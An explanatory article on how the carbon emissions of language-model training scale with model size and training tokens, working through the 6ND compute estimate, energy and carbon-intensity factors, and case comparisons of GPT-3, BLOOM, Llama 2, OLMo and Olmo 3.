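# How the carbon emissions of AI training scale with model size and dataset size

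## From parameters and tokens to tons of carbon dioxide

Training a large language model emits greenhouse gases mainly because it uses electricity. Hundreds or thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, and on most grids some of their power comes from coal or gas. Manufacturing the chips and servers adds to the total. Researchers report these emissions in metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2e), which converts each greenhouse gas to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Published figures vary widely. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) gives about 25 tCO2e for pre-training the largest of a family of dialogue models, while *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites an estimate of 3,088 tCO2e for OpenAI's GPT-4. Differences in hardware and location explain part of such gaps, and differences in model size and the amount of training text explain much of the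 rest.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. This computation depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers learned during training. The model's size, N, is the number of parameters. During training, software feeds existing text to the model, compares its predictions with the tokens that come next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. D is the number of tokens used in training, including repeats, so three passes over a billion-token collection count as three billion tokens.

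The loss, L, is the model's average error in predicting the next token. Larger models and more text both reduce it, with diminishing returns. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that doubling N lowered the loss by about 5% when data was not the constraint. Text is never fully predictable, so some loss, L0, remains however large N and D become. The loss above L0 is called the reducible loss.

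### The arithmetic behind 6ND

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues derived a simple estimate of it for the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Most of a transformer's work consists of multiplying tables of parameters by lists of numbers that represent tokens. In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part for every token. (A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, its active parameters, for any one token.)

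The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. The backward pass works out how each parameter contributed to the error. Here every layer of the model needs two multiplications of the same size as the one in the forward pass: one carries the error signal back to the layer before, and the other gives the correction to the layer's own parameters. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N per token, and the two passes together 6N. Over D tokens:

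**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the same estimate to companies that must work out whether their models cross the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. In one example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Companies may use other methods, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

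Some of that error comes from attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with others in its context (the stretch of text it processes at once). These comparisons take arithmetic that 6N does not count, and the amount per token grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues, who mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens, dropped the term. They considered it small as long as the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, is well above one twelfth of the context length. (The Commission's guidelines restate this condition with the parameter count in place of the width, a slip that would let practically any model pass.)

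Context lengths have since grown. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts the operations for an 8-billion-parameter model with a context of 8,192 tokens. Each token takes 45.0 billion operations from the parameters and 12.9 billion from attention, so attention makes up 22% of the total even though the model's width is six times the threshold. Kaplan and colleagues' counting method, which fits a model where each token attends only to the tokens before it, would halve the attention term, but attention would still make up about an eighth of the total.

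Recomputation adds operations too. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them can take more memory than the chips have, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds another 2N operations per token, a third more than the original 6N. The Commission lets companies leave recomputation out of their reported compute, but the chips still use electricity for it.

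The formula also covers only a single successful run. Developers first train many trial models to choose settings and data, and some runs fail. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has tracked the emissions from this development work for its open OLMo models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) attributed 159 of 493 tCO2e to development. For Olmo 3, a later family with more stages of training, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) attributed 2,757 of 4,251 tCO2e to development and only 647 to the final runs in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Applying 6ND to the released Olmo 3 models would therefore miss most of the emissions from creating them.

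### From operations to emissions

A chip's data sheet gives its peak speed. For the A100, a widely used graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA, the peak is 312 trillion operations per second, or 312 TFLOP/s. No training run sustains that, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that training achieves. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates it from the tokens processed per second and the operations that each token strictly needs, so time spent on recomputation shows up as lower utilisation. Dividing compute by the speed achieved gives the time:

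**chip-hours = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)**

Multiplying chip-hours by the power each chip draws gives the energy the chips use. Many developers use the rated maximum power, which is 400 W for the A100, but measured power tends to be lower. *LLM360 K2* (2025) gives around 340 W for A100s training a 65-billion-parameter model. Morrison and colleagues (2025) saw power vary between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum.

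There is some disagreement about how power and utilisation relate. *LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda and colleagues, 2023) and *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) multiply rated power by utilisation. Running time is already divided by utilisation, so the two utilisation terms cancel, and under these formulas a badly run cluster would use no more energy for a given job than a well-run one.

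Real chips draw less power when they are idle, but they still draw some. In one stage of Olmo 3's training, GPUs that sat idle about three quarters of the time drew 130 to 220 W each, against around 600 W for busy ones. The test cases in *LLMCarbon* fit this pattern. For Google's T5 model, Faiz and colleagues list a utilisation of 37%, a rated power of 450 W per chip and an average system power of 310 W. Using 310 W reproduces the published 46.7 tCO2e, whereas using 37% of 450 W would give about 25 tCO2e. Low utilisation therefore wastes energy, though probably less than a constant 400 W per chip would imply.

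Data centres also need electricity for cooling and for converting power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.1, each kilowatt-hour of computing takes another 0.1 kWh of overhead. *LaMDA* reports a PUE of 1.10 for Google's data centre, and Wang and colleagues take 1.2 to 1.7 as the typical range.

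PUE does not account for the processors, memory and network equipment that share a server with the GPUs, because these count as computing equipment. Morrison and colleagues (2026) multiply GPU energy by 1.74 to include them and then by a PUE of 1.2, so the total is more than double what the GPUs use. Most earlier work, including their own, used only GPU power and PUE, so its figures are too low by comparison, at least when they are based on measured GPU power rather than the rated maximum.

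The last factor is carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Wang and colleagues use 0.445 kg/kWh as a world average. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) applies a US average of 0.385 to every model, on purpose, to compare them as if they had all trained in the same place. Google's energy mix for LaMDA came to 0.056. With this factor the formula for operational emissions, those from the electricity used in training, is complete:

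**operational emissions = chip-hours × power × PUE × carbon intensity**

Carbon intensity has two common meanings. A location-based figure reflects the grid that physically supplies the data centre. A market-based figure credits the company for the renewable electricity it buys under contract, wherever that enters the grid. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) repeats Meta's figures of 1,999 tons location-based and 0 tons market-based for the same training. Only the location-based figure is useful for studying how emissions scale, because a market-based figure of zero does not change with N or D.

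Embodied emissions come from making the hardware. The usual method charges a training run for the share of the hardware's lifetime that it occupies:

**embodied emissions = manufacturing emissions per chip × chip-hours ÷ lifetime in hours**

In 2025 Morrison and colleagues assumed manufacturing emissions of 463 kg per GPU, which is an eighth of an earlier estimate for a whole server. Spread over an assumed life of four years, that is 0.013 kg per GPU-hour. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kg for a board with eight H100 GPUs, or 164 kg per GPU, but this excludes the rest of the server. NVIDIA gives 2,274 kg for the board with eight of the newer B200 chips.

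Embodied emissions are a small share of the total on an ordinary grid, 172 of the 4,251 tCO2e for Olmo 3, but they can make up most of it when the electricity is very clean. Faiz and colleagues estimate that hardware manufacturing would account for 92% to 95% of a model's life-cycle footprint in a Meta data centre with 97% renewable energy.

### A worked example

As an example, a model with 7 billion parameters is trained on 2 trillion tokens. Each chip has a peak of 312 TFLOP/s, runs at 40% utilisation and draws 400 W. The data centre has a PUE of 1.1, and the grid has a carbon intensity of 0.38 kg/kWh.

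Training requires 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Each chip achieves 124.8 TFLOP/s, so training takes about 187,000 chip-hours, or just under eight days on a thousand chips. The chips use 75 MWh, which the PUE raises to 82 MWh. Generating that electricity emits 31 tCO2e. Embodied emissions, at 0.013 kg per chip-hour, add about 2.4 tons, or 8%.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports very similar figures for Meta's 7-billion-parameter model: 184,320 GPU-hours and 31.22 tCO2e. The match in hours suggests that Meta's chips ran at about 40% utilisation. The match in tons is weaker evidence because Meta, as in the example, multiplied its hours by a rated 400 W instead of metering the electricity. Applying the factor of 1.74 for the rest of the server would raise the example to 143 MWh and 54 tCO2e.

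Doubling N or doubling D changes the result as follows:

| | Example | N doubled | D doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion | 7 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 286 | 143 | 571 |
| Compute (FLOP) | 8.4 × 10²² | 1.68 × 10²³ | 1.68 × 10²³ |
| Chip-hours | 187,000 | 374,000 | 374,000 |
| Energy (MWh) | 82 | 165 | 165 |
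| Operational emissions (tCO2e) | 31 | 63 | 63 |

On paper, the two training runs use the same amount of compute, but they produce different models. Their ratios of tokens to parameters, the usual measure of how a developer split the compute budget, differ by a factor of four.

In practice, doubling D and doubling N can also affect emissions differently. Doubling D makes the same run last twice as long, so utilisation and power should hardly change. Doubling N changes the workload itself, and the effect depends on how the model is enlarged. If a developer doubles the size of the 8-billion-parameter model above by widening its layers, the attention term grows by a factor of only about 1.4, so the operations per token increase by a factor of 1.87 rather than 2.

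Chip utilisation also changes with model size. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models trained on the same four H100 GPUs. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, reached only about one eighth of the chips' peak speed. Mid-sized models reached about 50%, and the 6-billion-parameter model reached less than that. This largest model has about 37 times as many parameters as the smallest but processed tokens only 15 times more slowly. For very small models, doubling N can therefore take much less than double the chip time.

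### Budgets in compute, energy, carbon and money

Comparing a larger model with more data requires a fixed budget, and it matters whether that budget is set in computation, energy or carbon. For example, LaMDA's largest model took 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP, 13% more than OpenAI's GPT-3, yet Google estimates that it used 0.4 times as much energy and that the LaMDA family's emissions were about one twenty-first of GPT-3's. The energy use was lower because the computing was more efficient, and the emissions were lower mostly because the electricity was cleaner. A developer with a fixed carbon budget could therefore use far more parameters or tokens in Google's data centre than on GPT-3's grid.

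The cost of training depends more on chip-hours than on electricity. *Collaborative Hardware and Software Design in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) puts the cost of electricity for training all four sizes of Llama 2 at about $158,000. The runs took 3.3 million GPU-hours. Even at an assumed rent of one dollar per GPU-hour, the chips would cost more than twenty times as much as the electricity, so a developer who minimises cost has little direct reason to save energy.

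Energy, carbon and money are fixed multiples of training compute, 6ND, when the chips, their utilisation and power, the data centre, the grid and the price per chip-hour all stay the same. In the worked example, emissions are 0.37 kg per 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute-optimal split, the division of a compute budget between N and D that gives the lowest loss, then also gives the lowest loss for a given amount of carbon. If utilisation varies with model size, the best split for compute may not be the best for carbon.

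Whether the electricity used in real training runs scales with N × D is an empirical question that is hard to answer. *The environmental impact of ICT* notes that most researchers have no data on the exact power consumption of the GPUs and instead estimate emissions from GPU-hours, power, PUE and carbon intensity. This builds much of the formula into the result. If enlarging the model and lengthening the run raise emissions equally, there is also the question of which reaches a given capability with the least carbon.

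## GPT-3 and BLOOM: similar size and data, very different emissions

Comparing GPT-3 and BLOOM is close to a natural experiment on how far N and D determine emissions. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. BLOOM is an open multilingual model from BigScience, a year-long project of over a thousand researchers that had free use of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The two models have almost the same number of parameters and trained on similar numbers of tokens, but the usual emissions figures are 552 tCO2e for GPT-3 and 25 tCO2e for BLOOM.

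GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 300 billion training tokens for it. The formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to OpenAI's total of 3.14 × 10²³. *BLOOM* (2022) reports 176.2 billion parameters and 366 billion training tokens for its model. The last 25 billion tokens were repeats, which the team added when new scaling laws came out during the run. The formula gives 3.87 × 10²³ FLOP for BLOOM, 23% more than for GPT-3. If emissions depended on N × D alone, BLOOM would also have emitted 23% more than GPT-3, or about 680 tCO2e.

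### Where the two figures come from

The section on energy use in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), mentions "several thousand petaflop/s-days" of compute but gives no electricity or emissions figures for training. The figure of 552 tCO2e comes from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley. Their estimate is only partly independent, because it uses data from OpenAI. OpenAI told them that its V100 GPUs had each run at 24.6 TFLOP/s and drawn 330 W on average, including a share of the server's power, and that the data centre had a PUE of 1.10. Dividing the compute by the speed gives 3.55 million GPU-hours. At 330 W, these take 1,170 MWh, or 1,287 MWh with the data centre's overhead.

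Patterson and colleagues did not know the carbon intensity at the Microsoft data centre that OpenAI used, so they assumed the US average of 0.429 kg/kWh. This makes the emissions figure for GPT-3 much less certain than the energy figure. Among the Google data centres in the same paper, carbon intensity before any credit for clean-energy purchases ranged from 0.201 kg/kWh in North Carolina to 0.545 kg/kWh in Taiwan. With those values, emissions from GPT-3's electricity would have ranged from 259 to 701 tCO2e.

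For BLOOM, by contrast, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, knew where the model was trained and that training took 1,082,990 GPU-hours on A100s. They could not track power through the whole run, so they multiplied the hours by the A100's rated maximum of 400 W and got 433 MWh. Wang and colleagues later described the calculation as drawing on internal energy logs, which overstates how much was measured. BLOOM was trained in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and at 0.057 kgCO2e/kWh the total comes to 24.7 tCO2e.

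The BLOOM figure leaves out PUE, which the 552 tCO2e for GPT-3 includes. Applying Jean Zay's PUE of 1.2 raises BLOOM's training to 520 MWh and 30 tCO2e, and lowers the ratio of GPT-3's emissions to BLOOM's from 22 to 19.

Luccioni and colleagues also give a wider total of 50.5 tCO2e, which adds 14.6 tonnes for idle power and 11.2 tonnes for making the hardware. To estimate idle power, they measured the part of the cluster that held the A100s. With the servers off, the network and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning on the servers without giving them work added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. They then calculated how much energy the 27 kW and 64 kW came to over the 118 days of training and added it to the 433 MWh.

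The sum of 690 MWh probably double-counts some energy, because a GPU's rated 400 W already includes its idle draw. A draw of 200 kW for 118 days comes to only 568 MWh, or about 32 tCO2e. The paper *BLOOM* gives a third total of 81 tCO2e, including 45 for idle consumption. All three totals are a small fraction of GPT-3's.

Making the hardware accounts for 22% of the 50.5 tCO2e. On the US average grid it would account for about 4%.

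### Splitting the gap

The table uses figures that include data-centre overhead (PUE) for both models. The ratio in the last row is the product of the ratios for compute, energy per operation, PUE and carbon intensity.

| | GPT-3 | BLOOM | GPT-3 ÷ BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 3.14 × 10²³ | 3.87 × 10²³ | 0.81 |
| Energy per 10¹⁸ FLOP, before PUE (kWh) | 3.73 | 1.12 | 3.3 |
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
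| Carbon intensity (kg/kWh) | 0.429 | 0.057 | 7.5 |
| Operational emissions (tCO2e) | 552 | 30 | 19 |

Carbon intensity is by far the largest factor in the difference. GPT-3's electricity would have emitted about 73 tCO2e on the French grid, and BLOOM's about 223 tCO2e on the US average grid. Differences in compute and PUE slightly narrow the gap.

The factor of 3.3 in energy per operation comes from newer chips and from better use of them. GPT-3's V100s have a peak of 125 TFLOP/s and ran at about 20% of it. BLOOM's A100s have a peak of 312 TFLOP/s, and dividing 6ND by the GPU-hours gives an average of 99 TFLOP/s, or 32% of peak. The A100 has 2.5 times the peak speed of the V100 for 1.2 times the power, and BLOOM's training ran at 1.6 times as high a fraction of peak speed as GPT-3's.

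*BLOOM* reports a higher speed, 156 TFLOP/s in the fastest configuration. Part of the difference may come from which operations are counted. Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2022) trained Arabic models on A100s with similar software. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, they report a useful speed of around 100 TFLOP/s and a hardware speed closer to 150. Recomputation would produce such a gap.

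The 3.3-fold difference in energy per FLOP is also less certain than the 7.5-fold difference in grid carbon intensity, because the two power figures cover different equipment. OpenAI's 330 W includes memory, fans and the host processor, while BLOOM's 400 W is the rating of the GPU alone. Comparing whole facilities avoids this problem. GPT-3 used 4.1 kWh per 10¹⁸ FLOP including overhead, and BLOOM used about 1.5, based on its measured power draw of 200 kW. That gives a ratio of 2.8, compared with 3.1 from the table's figures with PUE included, so the grid matters more by either method.

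A second pair of models shows the effect of the grid with the type of chip held constant. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCarbonEval*, list BLOOM beside GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters that also trained on A100s. GLM-130B took 3.12 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth less than BLOOM. Its emissions were 257 tCO2e against 24.7, on a grid with a carbon intensity of 0.581. Dividing emissions by carbon intensity gives 442 MWh for GLM-130B and 433 MWh for BLOOM. Almost the same amount of electricity led to ten times the emissions. (GLM-130B did use about a quarter more electricity per operation, so even the same chip does not fix that number.)

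### An early estimate and its correction

Much of the interest in these numbers goes back to Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They ran several language models on their own GPUs for up to a day each, sampled the power draw, and multiplied it by the training times published by the models' developers. To estimate emissions, they then applied a PUE of 1.58 and the US average carbon intensity.

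Their results already suggested that model size is a poor guide to emissions. Training the larger version of the original Transformer, with 213 million parameters, emitted 192 pounds (87 kg) of carbon dioxide equivalent. Training BERT, a Google model with 110 million parameters, emitted 1,438 pounds (652 kg). BERT was about half the size but emitted 7.5 times as much because its training took 7.5 times as many GPU-hours.

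Strubell and colleagues' best-known estimate was much larger, at 626,155 pounds (284 tCO2e), or about five times the lifetime emissions of an average car including fuel. It was for a neural architecture search, in which software trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used such a search to find an improved Transformer and reported that it took 979 million training steps in total. Strubell and colleagues multiplied that number by the emissions from one training step of the larger Transformer.

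Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, showed in 2021 that this was the wrong step to multiply by. To save money, the search had used a small stand-in task. Its candidate models were about as large as the smaller Transformer, so each step needed 2.3 times less computation, and each step processed an eighth as much text. Correcting the model size and the amount of text lowered the estimate from 284 to 15.2 tCO2e, still assuming the same hypothetical GPUs in an average US data centre. The search had actually run on Google's TPU chips, which did 3.3 times as much computation per unit of energy, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10. Correcting for those lowered the estimate to 3.2 tCO2e, 88 times less than the original.

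Most of that error came from N × D. Strubell and colleagues knew the number of steps but had the wrong model size and number of tokens per step. The correct figures were hard to find, and Patterson and colleagues concede that their own team's paper had scattered the information over several subsections. The remaining factor of nearly five came from the hardware and the data centre. The grid hardly mattered here, since Google's data centre in Georgia had almost the same carbon intensity as the US average.

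Journalists then made a mistake of their own by presenting the emissions from a neural architecture search as those from training a typical model. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, looked at 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 9% still repeated the claim about five cars. They also point out that the figure is now too low for many large language models. Google reports 1,248 tCO2e for its Gemma family, and Meta reports 11,390 tCO2e for Llama 3.

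One optimistic forecast also looks likely to be wrong. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) argued that projecting current trends forward would greatly overestimate emissions, because models, chips and data centres keep getting more efficient. It predicted that the footprint of training would shrink over the decade if developers adopted the best practices available. Meta's figure for Llama 3 is about twenty times the estimate for GPT-3, although one family of models cannot refute a conditional prediction about the whole field.

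### How much N and D can predict

The 2021 paper by Patterson and colleagues also covers two dense Google models, T5 and the chatbot Meena. With GPT-3, BLOOM and LaMDA, that makes five large dense models to compare. The paper's mixture-of-experts models need separate treatment. The energy figures here include data center overhead, measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE).

| Model | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Energy (MWh) | kWh per 10¹⁸ FLOP | tCO2e | kg CO2e per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
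|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 billion | 4.05 × 10²² | 86 | 2.1 | 47 | 1.15 |
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 1.12 × 10²³ | 232 | 2.1 | 96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1,287 | 4.1 | 552 | 1.76 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 3.55 × 10²³ | 451 | 1.3 | 25 | 0.07 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 3.87 × 10²³ | 520 | 1.3 | 30 | 0.08 |

T5 and Meena trained on the same generation of Google's chips. T5 has four times as many parameters as Meena, but training it took 36% as much compute and 37% as much energy, so ranking the two models by parameters alone would put them in the wrong order. T5's emissions were 48% of Meena's, a higher share than its compute, because it trained in Taiwan on a dirtier grid.

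Across all five models, energy per operation varies by a factor of about three and emissions per operation by a factor of about 25. LaMDA and BLOOM have similar emissions per operation because Google's electricity for LaMDA was about as clean as France's for BLOOM, and the two models' chips were about equally efficient.

The energy column is a weaker test of 6ND than it may seem, because for the Google models, the developers calculated compute from the chips' speed and running hours, and the same hours are used to calculate energy. A count from N and D can give a different compute figure, as it does for LaMDA. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists 674 billion tokens for that model and hence 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP, over 50% more than *LaMDA* reports. Google's chips would have had to run at 88% of their peak speed to do that much computation in the time, which is hard to believe, so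 the token count may be wrong or may count something else.

The factor of three also applies only to large models on chips suited to the work. Patterson and colleagues compared training the larger Transformer on two kinds of hardware, with N and D unchanged. Training took 316 kWh on older P100 GPUs in an average US data centre and 40 kWh, an eighth as much, on TPUs at Google's site in Iowa.

N and D thus give a close estimate of a dense model's compute if the published counts are right, and they give its energy use to within a factor of about three if the hardware is of a known and suitable kind. Converting that energy into tons of emissions requires the location, and even then the estimate is rough. When Patterson and colleagues tried two online calculators on their own models, choosing the nearest available region, the results ranged from about half to 2.4 times their own figures.

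Without the training location, the error can be much larger. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates emissions for many models, using assumptions where developers did not publish the data. Its estimate for BLOOM is 220 tCO2e, compared with published totals of 50 to 80, and it attributes the difference to its assumptions about where the model was trained and on what electricity. BLOOM's 520 MWh would produce 223 tCO2e on the average US grid, so the paper may well have estimated the energy about correctly but assumed the wrong country.

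## Llama 2 and OLMo: model families trained on equal amounts of data

GPT-3 and BLOOM used different chips on different grids, and those differences outweighed any effect of size on emissions. The effect of size is easier to isolate in a family of models from one developer. If every member trains on the same number of tokens and the same type of chip, the parameter count N is the main thing that changes. Meta's four Llama 2 models meet this condition, as do five small models from the Allen Institute for AI, the laboratory that developed OLMo.

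The elasticity of energy with respect to the number of parameters, N, is the exponent in a power law relating training energy to model size. With an elasticity of 0.8, a model with 10% more parameters takes about 8% more energy to train. For two models, the elasticity is the logarithm of their energy ratio divided by the logarithm of their size ratio. If every operation uses the same energy, the formula C ≈ 6ND implies an elasticity of 1 in both N and the number of training tokens, D.

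### Llama 2: emissions calculated from chip-hours

Meta trained all four Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens using A100 GPUs. *Llama 2* reports the hours, power and emissions in the table, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Parameters | GPU-hours | Power per GPU (W) | tCO2e | tCO2e per billion parameters | TFLOP/s per GPU (6ND ÷ time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 184,320 | 400 | 31.22 | 4.5 | 127 |
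| 13 billion | 368,640 | 400 | 62.44 | 4.8 | 118 |
| 34 billion | 1,038,336 | 350 | 153.90 | 4.5 | 109 |
| 70 billion | 1,720,320 | 400 | 291.42 | 4.2 | 136 |

Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters multiplies emissions by 9.3, an elasticity of 0.97. Emissions per billion parameters are within about 7% of the 4.5-ton average for all four models.

That is close to what 6ND predicts, but Meta did not meter the electricity. In every row, dividing the emissions by GPU-hours and power leaves the same 0.4235 kg/kWh. This is a PUE of 1.1 multiplied by 0.385, the US average carbon intensity from *LLaMA*. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, break down the figure for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same way. (Meta's text says that the calculation leaves out cooling, but the numbers do contain the 10% for overhead.)

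Because the power per GPU was fixed in advance, the emissions figures vary only with GPU hours. The elasticity therefore shows that the GPUs sustained similar speeds at all four model sizes, between 35% and 43% of their peak. This is evidence about how compute translates into chip time, but not about whether GPUs draw more power when they train a larger model. The hours also appear to be rounded, since they equal exactly 7.5, 15, 42.25 and 70 days on 1,024 GPUs.

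The 34-billion-parameter model has a lower power figure because Meta used two clusters, one that capped each GPU at 400 W and one that capped each at 350 W. Its GPUs also ran the slowest among the four models. A tighter power cap can slow a chip down, but the two clusters also had different networks, so the cause is uncertain. The model used a high number of GPU-hours per parameter, but its emissions per parameter were average.

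The GPUs probably drew less power than their caps. *LLM360 K2* reports 340 W per A100. At that power, Meta's emissions figures for the models listed at 400 W would fall by 15%. The elasticity would stay the same if GPUs drew 340 W at every model size.

### OLMo: metered runs from 20 million parameters up

Morrison and colleagues measured GPU power in their 2025 study of the OLMo models. They trained the models on servers with eight H100 GPUs each, using between 2 and 128 servers at a time. For each run, they logged the power drawn by the GPUs in one server at sub-second intervals and multiplied the result by the number of servers. They added the data centre's overhead using a PUE of 1.2 for the cluster in Texas that trained most of the models and 1.12 for one in Iowa. They describe their totals as a lower bound because they didn't include the power used by the rest of each server.

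The five smallest models are useful for isolating the effect of model size, N, because the institute trained each on 1.7 trillion tokens. For the smallest, this is 85,000 tokens per parameter. The institute trained these five for internal experiments and never released them. The table also includes the larger models, whose token counts differ.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, 6ND (FLOP) | Energy with PUE (MWh) | kWh per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
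|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.7 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 60 million | 1.7 trillion | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 150 million | 1.7 trillion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 300 million | 1.7 trillion | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 5 | 1.6 |
| 700 million | 1.7 trillion | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 8 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion | 3 trillion | 1.8 × 10²² | 30 | 1.7 |
| 7 billion (OLMo 2) | 4.05 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 157 | 0.9 |
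| 13 billion (OLMo 2) | 5.6 trillion | 4.4 × 10²³ | 288 (corrected) | 0.7 |

Between 20 and 700 million parameters, model size increases 35-fold but energy use increases only tenfold. The elasticity of energy with respect to size is 0.65 over this range, or 0.68 for a line fitted through all five models. Energy per operation falls by a factor of 3.5 over the same range. The 1-billion-parameter model does not fit this pattern, and the study does not explain why.

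The energy used to train the small models may consist of a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to model size. A formula of 0.6 MWh plus 10.6 MWh per billion parameters comes close to the measured energy of every model except the 300-million-parameter one, which used about a third more than the formula predicts. If so, the fixed part would make up almost three quarters of the energy for the smallest model and 7% for the 700-million-parameter model. An elasticity of 0.65 would describe only small models, and the value would approach 1 as N grows.

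There are good reasons to expect such a fixed overhead. A GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once, and the tables of numbers in a tiny model are too small to use its full capacity. Starting each operation, fetching data and exchanging results with other GPUs also take time that falls only slightly as the model gets smaller, and the GPUs keep drawing power while they wait.

Some of the apparent waste is attention arithmetic that 6ND leaves out, which accounts for a larger share of the computation in a narrow model. By Kaplan and colleagues' method of counting, attention adds about 4% to the operations of a model with a width of 4,096 and a context of 2,048 tokens. At a width of 256, which is plausible for a model with 20 million parameters, it would add two thirds.

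### Correcting the figure for the 13-billion-parameter model

Morrison and colleagues list 230 MWh for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which is inconsistent with the 101 tCO2e and 892 kilolitres of water in the same table row. The model was trained in Iowa, where they assume that each kilowatt-hour emits 0.351 kg of carbon dioxide and uses 3.10 litres of water. Dividing either total by its rate per kilowatt-hour gives 288 MWh.

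*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the developers' own report on the models, lists 257 MWh of GPU energy and a PUE of 1.12, so the correct figure is 288 MWh. The mistake may have come from dividing by 1.12 instead of multiplying, which gives roughly 230 MWh. The correction raises the total energy for all the training runs from 913 to 971 MWh. The total of 312 tCO2e doesn't change, because it already uses the right emissions for this model.

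The error affects how energy use appears to scale with model size. With 230 MWh, the larger OLMo 2 model would appear to use 43% less energy per operation than the smaller one. With 288 MWh, the difference is 29%, partly because of the lower PUE in Iowa. Counting only GPU energy, the difference is 24%. The two models trained mostly on different clusters and with different batch sizes (the amount of text processed between updates), so the remaining gap may not be due to model size.

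### Larger models: Olmo 3 and Apertus

Olmo 3, a newer family, gives a better test at the sizes that developers release. Morrison and colleagues measured GPU power in the same way in 2026. Both models trained on the same H100 cluster in Texas, and the researchers list 6 trillion tokens of pretraining for each.

| | 7 billion | 32 billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 234,475 | 1,050,287 | 4.5 |
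| Average power per GPU (W) | 621 | 649 | 1.05 |
| Data-centre energy (MWh) | 304 | 1,423 | 4.7 |

The larger OLMo model has 4.6 times as many parameters and took 4.7 times as much energy to train, so the elasticity of energy with respect to parameters is 1.02, which could not be established from Llama 2. GPUs drew only about 5% more power with the larger model, and they ran slightly faster, which offset almost half of that increase.

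The energy figures for Olmo 3 look higher than those for OLMo 2 because they include a factor of 1.74 for the parts of the servers other than the GPUs. Without that factor, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would come to 175 MWh, or 0.69 kWh per 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the larger model to 0.71 kWh per 10¹⁸ FLOP. The factor is the same for both models, so it does not affect the elasticity. However, if the rest of a server draws fairly constant power while the GPUs' draw varies, a single multiplier would be too small for runs whose GPUs spend much of their time waiting.

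Apertus, a Swiss family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, is much less useful for this purpose. Its developers assumed that each module, which combines a GPU with a processor, draws 560 W, so the energy figure is again proportional to hours because of how it was calculated. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7% more than 6ND.

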